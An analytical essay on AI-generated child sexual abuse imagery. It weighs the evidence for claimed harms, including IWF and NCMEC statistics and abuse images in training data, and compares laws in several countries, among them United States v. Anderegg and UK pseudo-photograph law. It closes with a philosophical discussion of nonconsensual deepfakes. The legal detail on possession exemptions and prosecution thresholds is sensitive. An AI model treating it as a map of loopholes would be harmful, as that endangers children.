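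Another version of the theory is that synthetic pictures might replace photographs of real abuse in people's collections. That would reduce demand for new photographs, and fewer children might be abused to supply it. There is no sign of this yet. In January 2026, IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* described 2025 as the worst year on record for the amount of CSAM IWF analysts had found, even though synthetic material was also growing quickly. This is weak evidence, since the analysts may have become better at finding the material.

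### Whether synthetic images hide real victims

When police find a new picture of child abuse, they try to identify the child, who may still be living with the abuser. A realistic synthetic picture can send them looking for someone who doesn't exist. If they come to expect synthetic pictures, they may also dismiss a photograph of a real child as fake. Defendants can exploit the same doubt. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence" in which an offender claims that genuine evidence of abuse was computer-generated.

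IWF analysts used to recognise many synthetic images by their polished look. By 2025 this no longer worked well, because some were as grainy and badly lit as ordinary family photographs. Analysts now often know a picture is synthetic only because they recognise the victim from earlier material.

Even a synthetic picture can lead investigators to a real child. According to *Generative AI (GAI)*, published by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, more than 275 children were identified as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them. An investigator who dismisses such a picture because it is AI-generated could leave a child with a dangerous adult.

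How much this matters depends partly on how many synthetic pictures there are. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 realistic AI-generated images for 2025, about 1% of the 449,298 images in which IWF analysts found child sexual abuse. The analysts classed only another 81 AI-generated images as prohibited, the British category for material such as cartoons, so almost all the AI-generated images counted were realistic. AI-generated videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

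The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in the whole of 2025, as bdnews24.com reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 (2026)*. These counts include only images that analysts found, so they leave out those that people keep to themselves, and they can rise because analysts search harder.

The American figures look far larger but are easy to misread. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. It divides most of them as follows:

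| Connection to AI | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division reported material and gave no information that police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Other companies found CSAM in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users tried to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing a prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Users used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no prompt in the report | More than 145,000 |
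| Other exploitation, such as through a chatbot | More than 3,000 |
| The report didn't make the role of AI clear | More than 133,000 |

Therefore, fewer than 1% of the 1.5 million reports were clearly about users who had generated or possessed synthetic CSAM. The Amazon reports concerned possible CSAM in the data the company had gathered to train its models.

NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that, according to Amazon, none of the company's reports involved AI-generated material. Its software had compared training data with fingerprints of known CSAM, using a deliberately loose threshold for a match. Amazon said this threshold produced a high percentage of false positives, so many of the files may not have been CSAM at all. Journalists and politicians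 misread the figures for months, and a newspaper headline announced that AI-generated images were flooding the internet.

Pfefferkorn blames both NCMEC, whose form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", and Amazon, which didn't explain what it meant by ticking it. Childlight, a research institute that studies child abuse, proposes separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children and mixtures of the two, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). These categories would also help answer the moral question, because only the first could consist of pictures without a real victim.

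Companies both overlook synthetic material and overstate how much of it there is. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had labelled only about 11,000. Someone has to separate AI-generated files from the rest before police can decide which children to look for. The AI-generated total is still small compared with the 61.8 million files that NCMEC received in 2025 alone, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*.

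The argument that synthetic images interfere with the search for victims is therefore fairly good. It doesn't depend on a theory about viewers' psychology, and analysts have described the problem from experience. But nobody has counted the investigations that failed because of it, and synthetic images are only about 1% of what the IWF finds, so they can't yet account for most of the difficulty in finding victims. Cartoons cause much less confusion, except when someone has altered a photograph of real abuse to look like a drawing.

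### Whether real victims are inside the model

An image generator learns from a vast number of existing pictures. If some of these were photographs of child abuse, images of real victims contributed to what the generator can do, even when it draws an imaginary child.

At least one major dataset used to train image models has included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION-5B is a public list of links to more than five billion images with captions, and developers used parts of it to train versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone can download. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it had searched the list using fingerprints of known CSAM and other methods, and that outside checks had confirmed more than a thousand of the images it found. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024, but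 this did not change the models that people had already downloaded.

Other developers now search their data before training. Amazon's search led to a large number of reports and may have kept abuse images out of the company's models, but the reports were of little use to police. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting system, complained in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that Amazon had provided almost no information about where the material came from. Police need that information because someone who put a photograph of abuse on the internet might still have access to the child.

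Removing every abuse image from the training data wouldn't necessarily prevent a model from making virtual CSAM. A model that has learned what children look like, and separately what sexual pictures of adults look like, may be able to combine the two. So a model's output of virtual CSAM doesn't prove that its training data included images of real victims.

If a model was trained on images of real children being abused, it isn't obvious what follows for any particular picture it makes. A thousand such images among billions have a minute effect on most of what the model draws, and if their presence taints every output, it taints landscapes too. It seems more natural to say that the developer wronged the victims by using records of their abuse to build a product, and refusing to draw a sexual picture of a child doesn't undo that wrong. Still, an output that resembles the abuse is more closely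 connected to the victims, and a survivor might reasonably object to that use of the images in particular.

The argument is much stronger when people train a model on pictures of particular victims. The IWF found subscription services that let customers choose among models of children, some clearly based on known victims of abuse. The resulting pictures show an identifiable child in a scene that never happened. They are not wholly synthetic, though they may look like virtual CSAM to someone who doesn't recognise the child.

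Doe v. X Corp, a lawsuit filed in August 2026, concerns Grok, the chatbot and image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026), the suit alleges that xAI trained Grok on CSAM and that Grok recreated victims' abuse. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports a further allegation that xAI knowingly lets Grok create sexual images of people without their consent, including CSAM, and uses those outputs for further training. If this last allegation is true, one user's request could help shape the pictures that a later version makes for everyone else. These are a plaintiff's claims, not findings by a court.

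Another class action, originally against xAI alone, now also names Stability AI. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports an allegation that Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1.0 on a dataset containing explicit material and released it without adequate safeguards. Explicit material can mean lawful pornography, so this allegation is weaker than a claim that the company trained the model on images of child abuse.

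### Grooming and extortion

The clearest harm to children comes from people who use fabricated pictures against them. NCMEC has seen cases of "sextortion", or sexual blackmail, in which a child refused to send a nude picture and the offender made one with AI, then used it to demand more pictures or money. The threat can work even though the child knows the picture is fake, because classmates and relatives may not.

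British figures suggest that fabricated sexual pictures of children are becoming more common. Report Remove helps under-18s get sexual pictures of themselves taken offline. According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), the service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed that at least some of the pictures were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. IWF analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 included material that met the legal definition of CSAM. The analysts relied on the children to say which pictures were fake, and children have been able to tick a box to report fakes only since 2025.

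Not all of these children were victims of extortion. The IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* says that 95% of the sextortion cases involved boys, whereas girls made up 97% of the children in the AI-generated images the IWF assessed in 2025. The rise in sextortion is therefore poor evidence about fabricated images, since many of the boys may have sent real ones.

Extortion also depends on a picture of an identifiable child. The risk of extortion is therefore a strong reason for a company to refuse to make morphed images and to block nudification tools, but it is almost no reason to refuse a picture of someone who doesn't exist.

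Synthetic material can also harm real children through grooming, in which an adult prepares a child for abuse. An adult can show a child any sexual picture to make abuse seem normal, and a friendly cartoon might work better than a photograph. A prosecutor quoted in the newspaper study of virtual CSAM warned that offenders could use cartoons in this way. *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026), a summary from the Illinois State Bar Association, describes a case in which prosecutors charged a man with using AI to produce hyper-realistic sexual images of children and sending such material to a child under sixteen. The charge concerns a direct danger to a real child, whether or not the pictures showed anyone real. But such cases don't show how often this happens, or whether other pornography would have served the offender equally well.

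The ratings below concern how well the evidence supports each claim. A weak rating can belong to a claim that is true.

| Claim | Strength of evidence | Realistic images | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing leads to abuse | Weak. Viewing and abuse are associated, but the studies can't show that one causes the other | Possibly | Possibly, but there is hardly any research |
| Viewing replaces abuse | Weak. The main evidence is a national trend with many other possible causes | Possibly | Possibly, but there is hardly any research |
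| Synthetic images hide real victims | Moderate. Analysts describe the problem, but nobody has counted the children missed | Yes | Rarely, except for photographs altered to look like drawings |
| Real victims are inside the model | Strong for some datasets and models, unproven for many others | Yes, if the model learned from abuse images | Yes, if the same model makes them |
| Offenders use fabricated pictures for extortion | Strong that it happens, weak on how often | Yes, if they show an identifiable child | Very little, because few people would mistake a drawing for a photograph |
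| Offenders use synthetic pictures for grooming | Weak. The evidence is individual cases and professional opinion | Yes | Yes |

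## Where the law stands when no real child is shown

Governments have used most of these claims about harm to defend bans on virtual CSAM. In 2002 the US Supreme Court judged the claims too weak to justify banning pictures that are not obscene. Britain and Canada ban many such pictures whether or not the child exists, while Japan's child pornography law does not cover imaginary children.

### Obscenity, real children and the home

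The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including pictures, against the government. Obscenity falls outside that protection. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), prosecutors have to prove three things about a work:

1. An average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, shameful or morbid) interest in sex.
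2. It shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
3. As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Most pornography isn't obscene by this test.

Even obscene material has some protection at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his house. It held that a state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home, and that the aim of protecting his mind from its effects doesn't justify doing so. But later decisions held that nobody has a right to sell, import or transport such material, even for private use.

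In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that states could ban child pornography whether or not it was obscene. The defendant had sold an undercover officer two films of young boys. The Court reasoned that such films were a permanent record of abuse, that their circulation added to the child's injury, and that sales gave people a motive to produce more. It also saw very little value in them as speech.

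*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended the ban to the home. Police had found four sexual photographs of adolescents in the defendant's house, and he relied on *Stanley*. The Court answered that Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploited children, not to protect his mind. So an American could keep an obscene film of adults at home but not a photograph of child abuse. None of these cases involved images of imaginary children.

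### The government's arguments in 2002

In 1996, Congress extended the ban on child pornography to pictures that show no real child. The new law covered any picture that "is, or appears to be" of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, which included computer-made images and films with young-looking adult actors. The O'Connor Institute's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* lists the law's challengers as a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and an erotic photographer.

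The challengers to the ban won. The official summary of the Supreme Court's *Ashcroft, Attorney General, et al. v. Free Speech Coalition et al* (2002) explains that the ban was inconsistent with *Miller*, because a single explicit scene could make a film illegal whatever its merits. Teenage sexuality has been a theme of art and literature for centuries, and FIRE's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, a summary by a free-speech organisation, names *Traffic* and *American Beauty* as films at risk. *Ferber* didn't support the ban either, because that ruling depended on the abuse of a child in making the picture.

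The government also argued that, among other harms, adults could use virtual CSAM to seduce children. The Court replied that the government can't ban material fit for adults just because it might reach a child. This still seems right, since a state can punish an adult who shows a child any sexual picture.

The government then argued that the pictures strengthen the desires of people attracted to children. The Court found only a remote connection between the pictures and any later abuse, and said that a "mere tendency" to encourage crime is not enough to justify a ban. The University of Virginia's *Free Speech* includes the principle behind this answer, that "the right to think is the beginning of freedom". The Court left room for a ban if the government could show a much stronger and more direct connection. Later research has confirmed that some viewers are dangerous, but it has not confirmed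 that the pictures made them dangerous.

The government's third argument was that eliminating the market for real CSAM also required banning virtual CSAM. The Court found this implausible, reasoning that if the two were interchangeable, few pornographers would risk prosecution by abusing real children. That prediction has not come true so far. Synthetic pictures can now pass for photographs, yet the IWF found a record amount of CSAM in 2025. The Court was thinking of people who produce pictures for money, but someone who abuses a child and photographs the abuse may not want a substitute.

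Finally, the government said that realistic virtual images would make it hard to prove that any picture showed a real child. The Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Technology has strengthened this argument of the government's more than its others. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, wrote that the government might have a compelling reason for a narrow ban if defendants began to escape conviction by raising this doubt. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have upheld the ban for computer-made pictures that were virtually indistinguishable from pictures of real children.

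The government also pointed out that the 1996 law let some defendants escape conviction by proving that only adults had posed. The Court doubted that a defendant should have to prove his speech lawful, and noted that people charged only with possession couldn't use this defence. It did not rule on morphed images, because nobody had challenged the separate provision covering them.

### Congress's reply

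Congress tried again with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which counts a computer-made picture as child pornography if it is "indistinguishable" from one of a real minor. A defendant can escape conviction by proving that no actual child was used to make the picture, a defence that a U.S. Senate (2003) report on the bill called "absolute". The Act also made it a crime to offer or request material as real child pornography, even if the material is virtual or doesn't exist, and the Supreme Court upheld that offence in *United States v. Williams* (2008).

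Section 1466A, which relies on obscenity law, is the more important provision for pictures without a real child. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1466A* (2023) covers pictures "of any kind", including drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, and applies even if the minor does not exist. Its first branch bans obscene depictions of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. Its second bans certain graphic depictions that lack serious value, without requiring prosecutors to prove the rest of the *Miller* test.

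Under either branch, producing, distributing or receiving such a picture carries five to twenty years in prison. The maximum for running a business in ordinary obscene material is five years. Possession alone carries a lower range. Someone who possessed fewer than three pictures has a defence if he promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police.

*United States v. Whorley* (4th Circuit, 2008) tested the first branch. A man had used a computer at a Virginia employment office to receive obscene Japanese-style cartoons of children. The appeals court upheld his convictions, holding that a cartoon can be obscene without showing a real child. *Stanley* didn't protect him because prosecutors had charged him with receiving the pictures through commerce, not with having them at home.

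Christopher Handley, a comics collector in Iowa, had more success against the second branch. Investigators seized about 1,200 items from his home and judged that about 80 of them contained drawings of children being sexually abused. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), a federal trial judge held the second branch unconstitutional, because a picture without a real child has to meet the full *Miller* test before the government can ban it. The judge upheld the first branch, so a jury would still have had to decide whether the comics were obscene. Handley's lawyer thought a jury that saw the drawings would be very unlikely to acquit him, so Handley pleaded guilty and received six months in prison.

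The ruling protects works of serious value in principle, but an artist or collector can't be sure how a jury will judge a particular work. Handley faced years in prison if he guessed wrong. Many people facing that risk would rather avoid a borderline picture, and a company's lawyers would probably advise it to do the same.

Prosecutors still use the law against drawings. In the Eighth Circuit case *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), officers found three sexual anime images, of boys with a woman, on Seaton's computer. In March 2026, his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction for a hand-drawn cartoon of no real person (Hall and Carpenter, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

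Prosecutors also use obscenity law against users of hosted generators. The Justice Department (2026) describes how a Missouri jury took about 50 minutes to convict a man who had received photographs of real children and used an AI website to depict female celebrities as abused minors. The celebrities were real people, so those pictures were not wholly synthetic, but the case shows that people who use a commercial website can still face an obscenity charge.

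### United States v. Anderegg

*Anderegg* concerns allegedly obscene pictures that were kept at home. The case began in October 2023, when Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated CSAM. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. The Justice Department alleges that he made thousands of realistic images of young children with Stable Diffusion, which he ran on his own laptop. The government concedes that none of the charged images depicts a real child.

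Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring obscene material to a child under sixteen, and possessing at least one such image. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. Three Seventh Circuit judges upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026 in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

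Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the whole opinion. The government first argued that the case differed from *Stanley* because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government had also conceded at the hearing that its possession charge rested only on what Anderegg had at home.

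The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults. The judges disagreed because the decision in *Stanley* depended on where the material was, not what it showed.

The remaining question was whether obscene virtual CSAM should be an exception, as photographs of real children had been in *Osborne*. The government warned about grooming, the normalisation of abuse, the market for real CSAM and the difficulty of telling real pictures from synthetic ones. The judges compared its brief with the one it had filed to defend the 1996 law and found that it repeated the old arguments without the stronger evidence the Supreme Court had asked for. They had misgivings about applying a decision from before modern image generators, but said that only the Supreme Court could change it.

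The judges' reliance on the 2002 decision is open to question because the 1996 law covered pictures that weren't obscene, which are protected speech everywhere, while Section 1466A's first branch covers only obscene pictures, which have no such protection outside the home. A reason too weak to ban protected speech might still be strong enough to ban obscene material. But *Stanley* protects possession at home even when the material itself is unprotected, so the government still needs a compelling reason to ban it there. This is a fair reading of the precedents, though the Supreme Court could weigh the same reasons differently.

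The holding applies only to one man's possession of certain pictures at home, and it binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It doesn't cover making, sending or receiving them, and it has no bearing on pictures of real children. The production, distribution and transfer charges remain, so Anderegg may have a right to keep the pictures even if making them was a crime.

Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, also wrote a concurrence, which Judge Joshua Kolar joined. Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises, and suggested that the time Justice Thomas foresaw may have come. He also raised an argument the government had not made, that demand for synthetic pictures could increase demand for photographs of real abuse if developers train generators on them. This would revive the concern about markets from *Osborne*.

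The argument about training is new and plausible, but nobody has shown that developers pay for such photographs or encourage anyone to take them. LAION-5B only listed pictures that were already on the internet. The concurrence has only modest evidence that synthetic images burden the police, including testimony from March 2024. According to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from the National Association of Attorneys General, about 4,700 of the 36.2 million reports that NCMEC received in 2023 were flagged as connected to generative AI. The problem has grown since, but Lee himself wrote that the record in the case was too limited to settle these questions.

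The case appears not to have been reheard, and nobody had reported a petition to the Supreme Court by early December 2026. The ordinary deadline was 23 November, but a justice can extend it by up to 60 days. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) argues that the decision shows why the Court needs to clarify the law on obscenity and virtual CSAM.

The First Amendment also applies to state laws, even when they classify a virtual picture as child pornography instead of obscenity. Wisconsin has extended its definition of child pornography to virtual images. *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that a defendant facing three possession counts under that law has raised constitutional objections.

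### Countries that ban by appearance

Gullon-Scott (2026) observes in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the constitutional framework behind *Anderegg* has no real counterpart in the United Kingdom. Since 1994 the law in England and Wales has treated a "pseudo-photograph", an image that appears to be a photograph, much like a photograph. If the predominant impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats that person as one, even if some physical features look adult. Making or distributing an indecent pseudo-photograph carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing one up to five. Saving a picture to a computer counts as making it.

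Drawings come under a separate offence in the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which bans possession of "prohibited images" of children and expressly includes imaginary children. The picture must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must show one of several listed kinds of sexual content. The maximum sentence is three years. The Act exempts films that the official classification body has approved, but not scenes extracted from them for sexual arousal. Ost finds this possession offence very hard to justify. A drawing traced from a photograph of a child falls under the stricter law on photographs instead.

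Canada uses one definition for both styles. Its Criminal Code covers pictures of a person who "is or is depicted as being" under eighteen, and the Supreme Court held in *R v Sharpe* (2001) that "person" includes an imaginary one. The Court upheld the ban on possession but made two exceptions. One protects material that someone creates alone and keeps solely for personal use, such as a diary or a drawing. The other protects private recordings of lawful sexual activity, so it has little bearing on pictures of imaginary people.

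The Canadian and American courts considered similar claims about harm, and both had incomplete evidence. The Canadian judges required only a reasoned apprehension of harm, not scientific proof, while the American judges required a strong and direct connection to harm. Much of the difference between the two countries' laws comes from this choice about who should bear the risk when the evidence is unclear.

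The first *Sharpe* exception is hard to apply to image generators. Someone who types a prompt relies on a model that others built, unlike someone who sketches an imaginary scene in a notebook, who has plainly made it alone. With a hosted generator, the company's computers also make the picture and may store it. A Canadian user would be unwise to count on the exception, and the company can't claim it for pictures it delivers to customers.

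Directive 2011/93/EU sets minimum rules for the European Union. It requires member states to criminalise the production, distribution and possession of child pornography, which it defines to include "realistic images" of a child. Ordinary cartoons generally fall outside the definition, though a member state can go further. Member states may exempt pictures of an adult who looked like a child. They may also exempt realistic images that someone makes and keeps solely for private use, provided that the maker used no pornographic material showing a real child, or a real person who appears to be one, and there is no risk that the images will spread.

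If a model was trained on photographs of abuse, a court might decide that its pictures don't meet the condition about production. The person using the model would probably have no way to check the training data.

The European Commission proposed a replacement directive in February 2024. Its broader definition covers "reproductions or representations" as well as realistic images, in order to include AI-generated material. The Council, which represents member governments, settled its position that December, and the European Parliament settled its own in June 2025. The two then began negotiating a common text.

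Japan's approach is nearly the opposite of Britain's. Its child pornography law protects real children, and when parliament criminalised private possession in 2014, it left out manga, anime and computer graphics of imaginary children. But in 2020 the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for computer graphics based on photographs of a real child. The general obscenity law can still apply to someone who distributes fictional pictures, whatever the age of the characters.

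These countries can all belong to the same treaty because its rules on this point are optional. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, covers images of people who appear to be minors and realistic images of minors who don't exist. But a state may opt out of both provisions and of the duty to criminalise possession. The United States accepted the two provisions only as far as its Constitution and federal law allow.

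The table covers pictures of wholly imaginary children. The American rows apply to obscene pictures, and the British rows give the law in England and Wales.

| Place and style | Making | Sharing | Possessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, realistic | Crime | Crime | Crime by statute, but *Anderegg* protects possession at home in three states |
| United States, drawn | Crime | Crime | Crime by statute, and the reasoning of *Anderegg* would apply at home |
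| Britain, realistic | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Britain, drawn | No separate offence, but the maker will usually possess the picture | Possible crime under general obscenity law | Crime if it is a prohibited image |
| Canada, realistic or drawn | Crime, except for material made alone and kept for personal use | Crime | Crime, with the same exception |
| EU directive, realistic | Crime, but states may exempt private use | Crime | Crime, but states may exempt private use |
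| EU directive, drawn | Generally left to each state | Generally left to each state | Generally left to each state |
| Japan, realistic or drawn | Outside the child pornography law | Possible crime under general obscenity law | No offence if kept privately |

### What a company may infer

A user can't invoke the First Amendment against a company that refuses a request, because the amendment restrains only the government. *Stanley* stops a state from prosecuting a man for what he keeps at home, but it doesn't oblige anybody to supply him. The company may have free-speech rights of its own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to carry can be protected expression, and a similar argument might apply to a company's choice of which pictures to make. The First Amendment would apply if officials threatened a company to make it refuse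 lawful pictures, since the government would be using the company to censor.

The *Anderegg* decision gives a hosting company no protection either. Prosecutors can still try Anderegg for producing his pictures, even though he allegedly made them on his own laptop. When a host fulfils a similar request, its computers make the picture and send it to the customer, often across a state or national border. Those acts resemble production and distribution, which *Stanley* has never protected. The company's criminal liability would depend partly on what its staff knew, but the right to possess obscene pictures at home would be no defence.

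American law is also a poor model for a written rule. A classifier can't determine a community's standards or whether an unfinished graphic novel will have serious value as a whole. The *Miller* test was designed for a jury with a complete work in front of it, whereas a generator receives one request at a time. The British test for realistic pictures is closer to what software can attempt, because it depends on the impression the picture gives.

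A company with customers in several countries could apply different rules in each. It would gain very little by doing this for realistic sexual pictures that appear to show children, since making and sharing them is a crime in most of these countries and the moral case for refusing is strong everywhere. Drawings of characters whose age is unclear are harder. Possessing the same cartoon might be legal in Tokyo and a crime in London, so a company that applies the strictest rule worldwide will refuse some work that is legal where the artist lives.

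An artist whose request is refused usually has no legal remedy. The US Supreme Court struck down the 1996 law partly to protect serious films about teenage sexuality, but a company can still refuse to make a non-sexual storyboard for such a film without giving a reason. Only the company's own rule and a way to appeal refusals would protect that kind of work.

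## What is wrong with making an intimate image of a real person

Most people think that a man may have a private sexual fantasy about a colleague without asking her, but that he may not make a fake nude picture of her without asking. In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman argued that these two opinions are hard to reconcile if nobody else ever sees the picture, a problem he called the pervert's dilemma.

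### The pervert's dilemma

Öhman wrote about deepfakes, which are realistic pictures, videos or recordings, made with machine learning, of people doing or saying things they never did. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), who argue that creating sexual deepfakes should be a crime, object to the word "deepfake" partly because the man who coined it developed the technology to make pornography.

In Öhman's example, a woman has posted videos of herself online, and a man uses them to make a pornographic video of her that he knows she would not want. Öhman adds two conditions: she can never find out, and nobody can pass the video to anyone else. He then sets out three claims:

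1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without her consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without her consent is normally permissible.
3. Under the two conditions, there is no morally relevant difference between them.

These claims can't all be true, and the third is harder to reject than it looks. The extra work of making a video doesn't make it worse than a fantasy, since an elaborate fantasy is no worse than a fleeting one, and a generator now needs only a sentence. The second condition rules out the risk that the file leaks.

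Öhman argues that the verdict depends on how much of the surrounding society we take into account. Considered alone, the man's video is no worse than a fantasy. But men make nearly all such videos, and nearly all show women. Together the videos help to reduce women to sexual objects, even if no single one makes a noticeable difference. He thinks sexual fantasies as such have no comparable role. His view also explains why a deepfake of the actress Jennifer Lawrence seems worse to him than one of George W. Bush.

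This answer gives up the first claim for the isolated case, the case that made the dilemma interesting. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, asks us to imagine a rich, white, heterosexual man in place of the woman. Most people would probably say that the video still wrongs him, and the oppression of women can't be the reason. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, makes the related complaint that arguments about harm to viewers, or to women as a group, even if correct, don't explain why the person in the picture has a grievance of her own.

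The contrast with fantasy is also weak. Öhman cites a study in which men thought about sex about 19 times a day and women about 10, which does not show that fantasy is unrelated to gender.

His argument works better against a company than against an individual. The man can say that his own contribution makes no difference to the total, but a company that hosts a generator can't, because it sets a rule for all its users at once.

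### What the person depicted can complain of

The obvious complaint is that the picture invades the privacy of the person it depicts. Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in 2019 for a right to sexual privacy, meaning control over who sees one's body and who learns about one's intimate life. She counted fabricated sex videos as violations of this right because they exhibit people's sexuality without their consent and give them a sexual identity they did not choose.

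But a fabricated nude reveals nothing about the woman's real body. If the man started from a photograph that she had made public, he has learned nothing new about her, and Benn concludes that he has only simulated a violation of privacy. Citron's idea can still hold if sexual privacy includes control over how one is shown as well as over real information, but the argument then depends far more on control than on secrecy.

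Defamation, a false claim that damages someone's reputation, doesn't explain the wrong any better. A fabricated picture does misrepresent the person, but it can be objectionable even if it shows sex that nobody looks down on. Benn adds that a fabricated picture of a child being abused doesn't make the child look depraved. An objection based on viewers' contempt for the victim would also disappear if viewers became more decent.

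In 2023, the philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins proposed that people have a broader right not to have others tamper with their social identity, which is roughly who they are in the eyes of those around them. They think people need some control over this identity to manage their relationships. Someone who knowingly circulates a false sexual picture of a living person interferes with that control. Story and Jenkins conclude that sharing such a picture without consent is always wrong to some degree, though other reasons could in principle outweigh the wrong. Putting one film star's face into another's superhero film is harmless by comparison, because it doesn't affect anything socially significant.

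They are less sure that a man wrongs a woman if he makes an intimate picture of her and looks at it alone. The picture may change how he treats her, but so may a fantasy, and he may not intend to change her standing with anyone.

Kirkpatrick thinks their account also misses something about sharing. He imagines someone re-enacting a pornographic actor's published scene frame by frame with a body double, then adding the actor's face. The copy gives no false impression of what the actor did, but the actor still seems to have a complaint, much as you would if someone you owed £50 forged your signature on a cheque for that amount.

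In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter (2021) argues that a fake intimate image of a real person violates that person's right to digital self-representation. She draws partly on Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends, and partly on the importance of the face and voice, through which other people recognise us and we recognise ourselves. This importance explains why a realistic fake is so hard to dismiss. A woman identified as Kate, who found herself in one, said that "you desperately want to say, 'That's not me!'"

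It is not entirely clear whether this right covers a picture that nobody sees. Kirkpatrick reads de Ruiter as explaining only what is wrong with distribution. But de Ruiter says that others may not manipulate someone's image in realistic footage that the person would object to, which seems to forbid making it. She also says that a pornographic deepfake would wrong its target even if only the target saw it. However, her explanation concerns how a person's identity forms in dealings with others, and a picture kept completely secret plays no part in those dealings.

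Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe three harms, the first of which they call virtual domination. The maker of a pornographic deepfake turns a particular woman into a digital toy that does whatever he orders, so making the image seems wrong even if he never shares it.

The second harm is that the image can force the victim to speak about it. Rini and Cohen retell a legend that Lyndon Johnson told an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. Nobody would believe it, but the opponent would have to deny it. A woman whose colleagues have seen a fabricated nude may have to discuss her body with her employer, even if everyone accepts that the picture is fake.

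The third harm is to memory. In one experiment that Rini and Cohen cite, people who saw doctored footage of themselves cheating in a gambling game signed false confessions, and many invented reasons for having cheated. A series of subtle fakes might make someone doubt her memory in general. This danger is serious but seems less typical of intimate images, since most victims know that the scene never happened, though someone who remembers little of a drunken evening might be less certain.

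Benn's own account is the simplest. Consent to sex is not consent to a picture of it. For example, a couple who have sex in a rented flat haven't agreed to be filmed by a hidden camera there. Benn concludes that making a sexual picture of someone requires that person's consent, even if the maker starts with an innocent photograph and adds the sexual content. A parent can't give that consent on a child's behalf, and accepting a website's terms of service isn't enough either.

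The hidden camera is an imperfect comparison, because it records something private and an image generator does not. Someone who thinks the camera is wrong only because it spies on people won't accept that a fabricated picture needs consent too. Benn needs to explain why people have a say over false pictures of themselves, including those that never affect them.

### A picture that nobody discovers

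Some acts seem to wrong people without harming them, which the harm principle can't easily explain. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a man who lets himself into your house while you are out and naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets, damages nothing and leaves no trace. You are no worse off, but he has wronged you, because you get to decide who uses your bed.

John Gardner and Stephen Shute make a similar argument about rape, a far graver act. They consider a victim who is unconscious, suffers no injury and never learns of the rape. This is plainly a serious wrong, and they say the reason is that the rapist uses a person as a mere thing. If they are right, the victim's suffering makes rape worse but is not the whole reason it is wrong.

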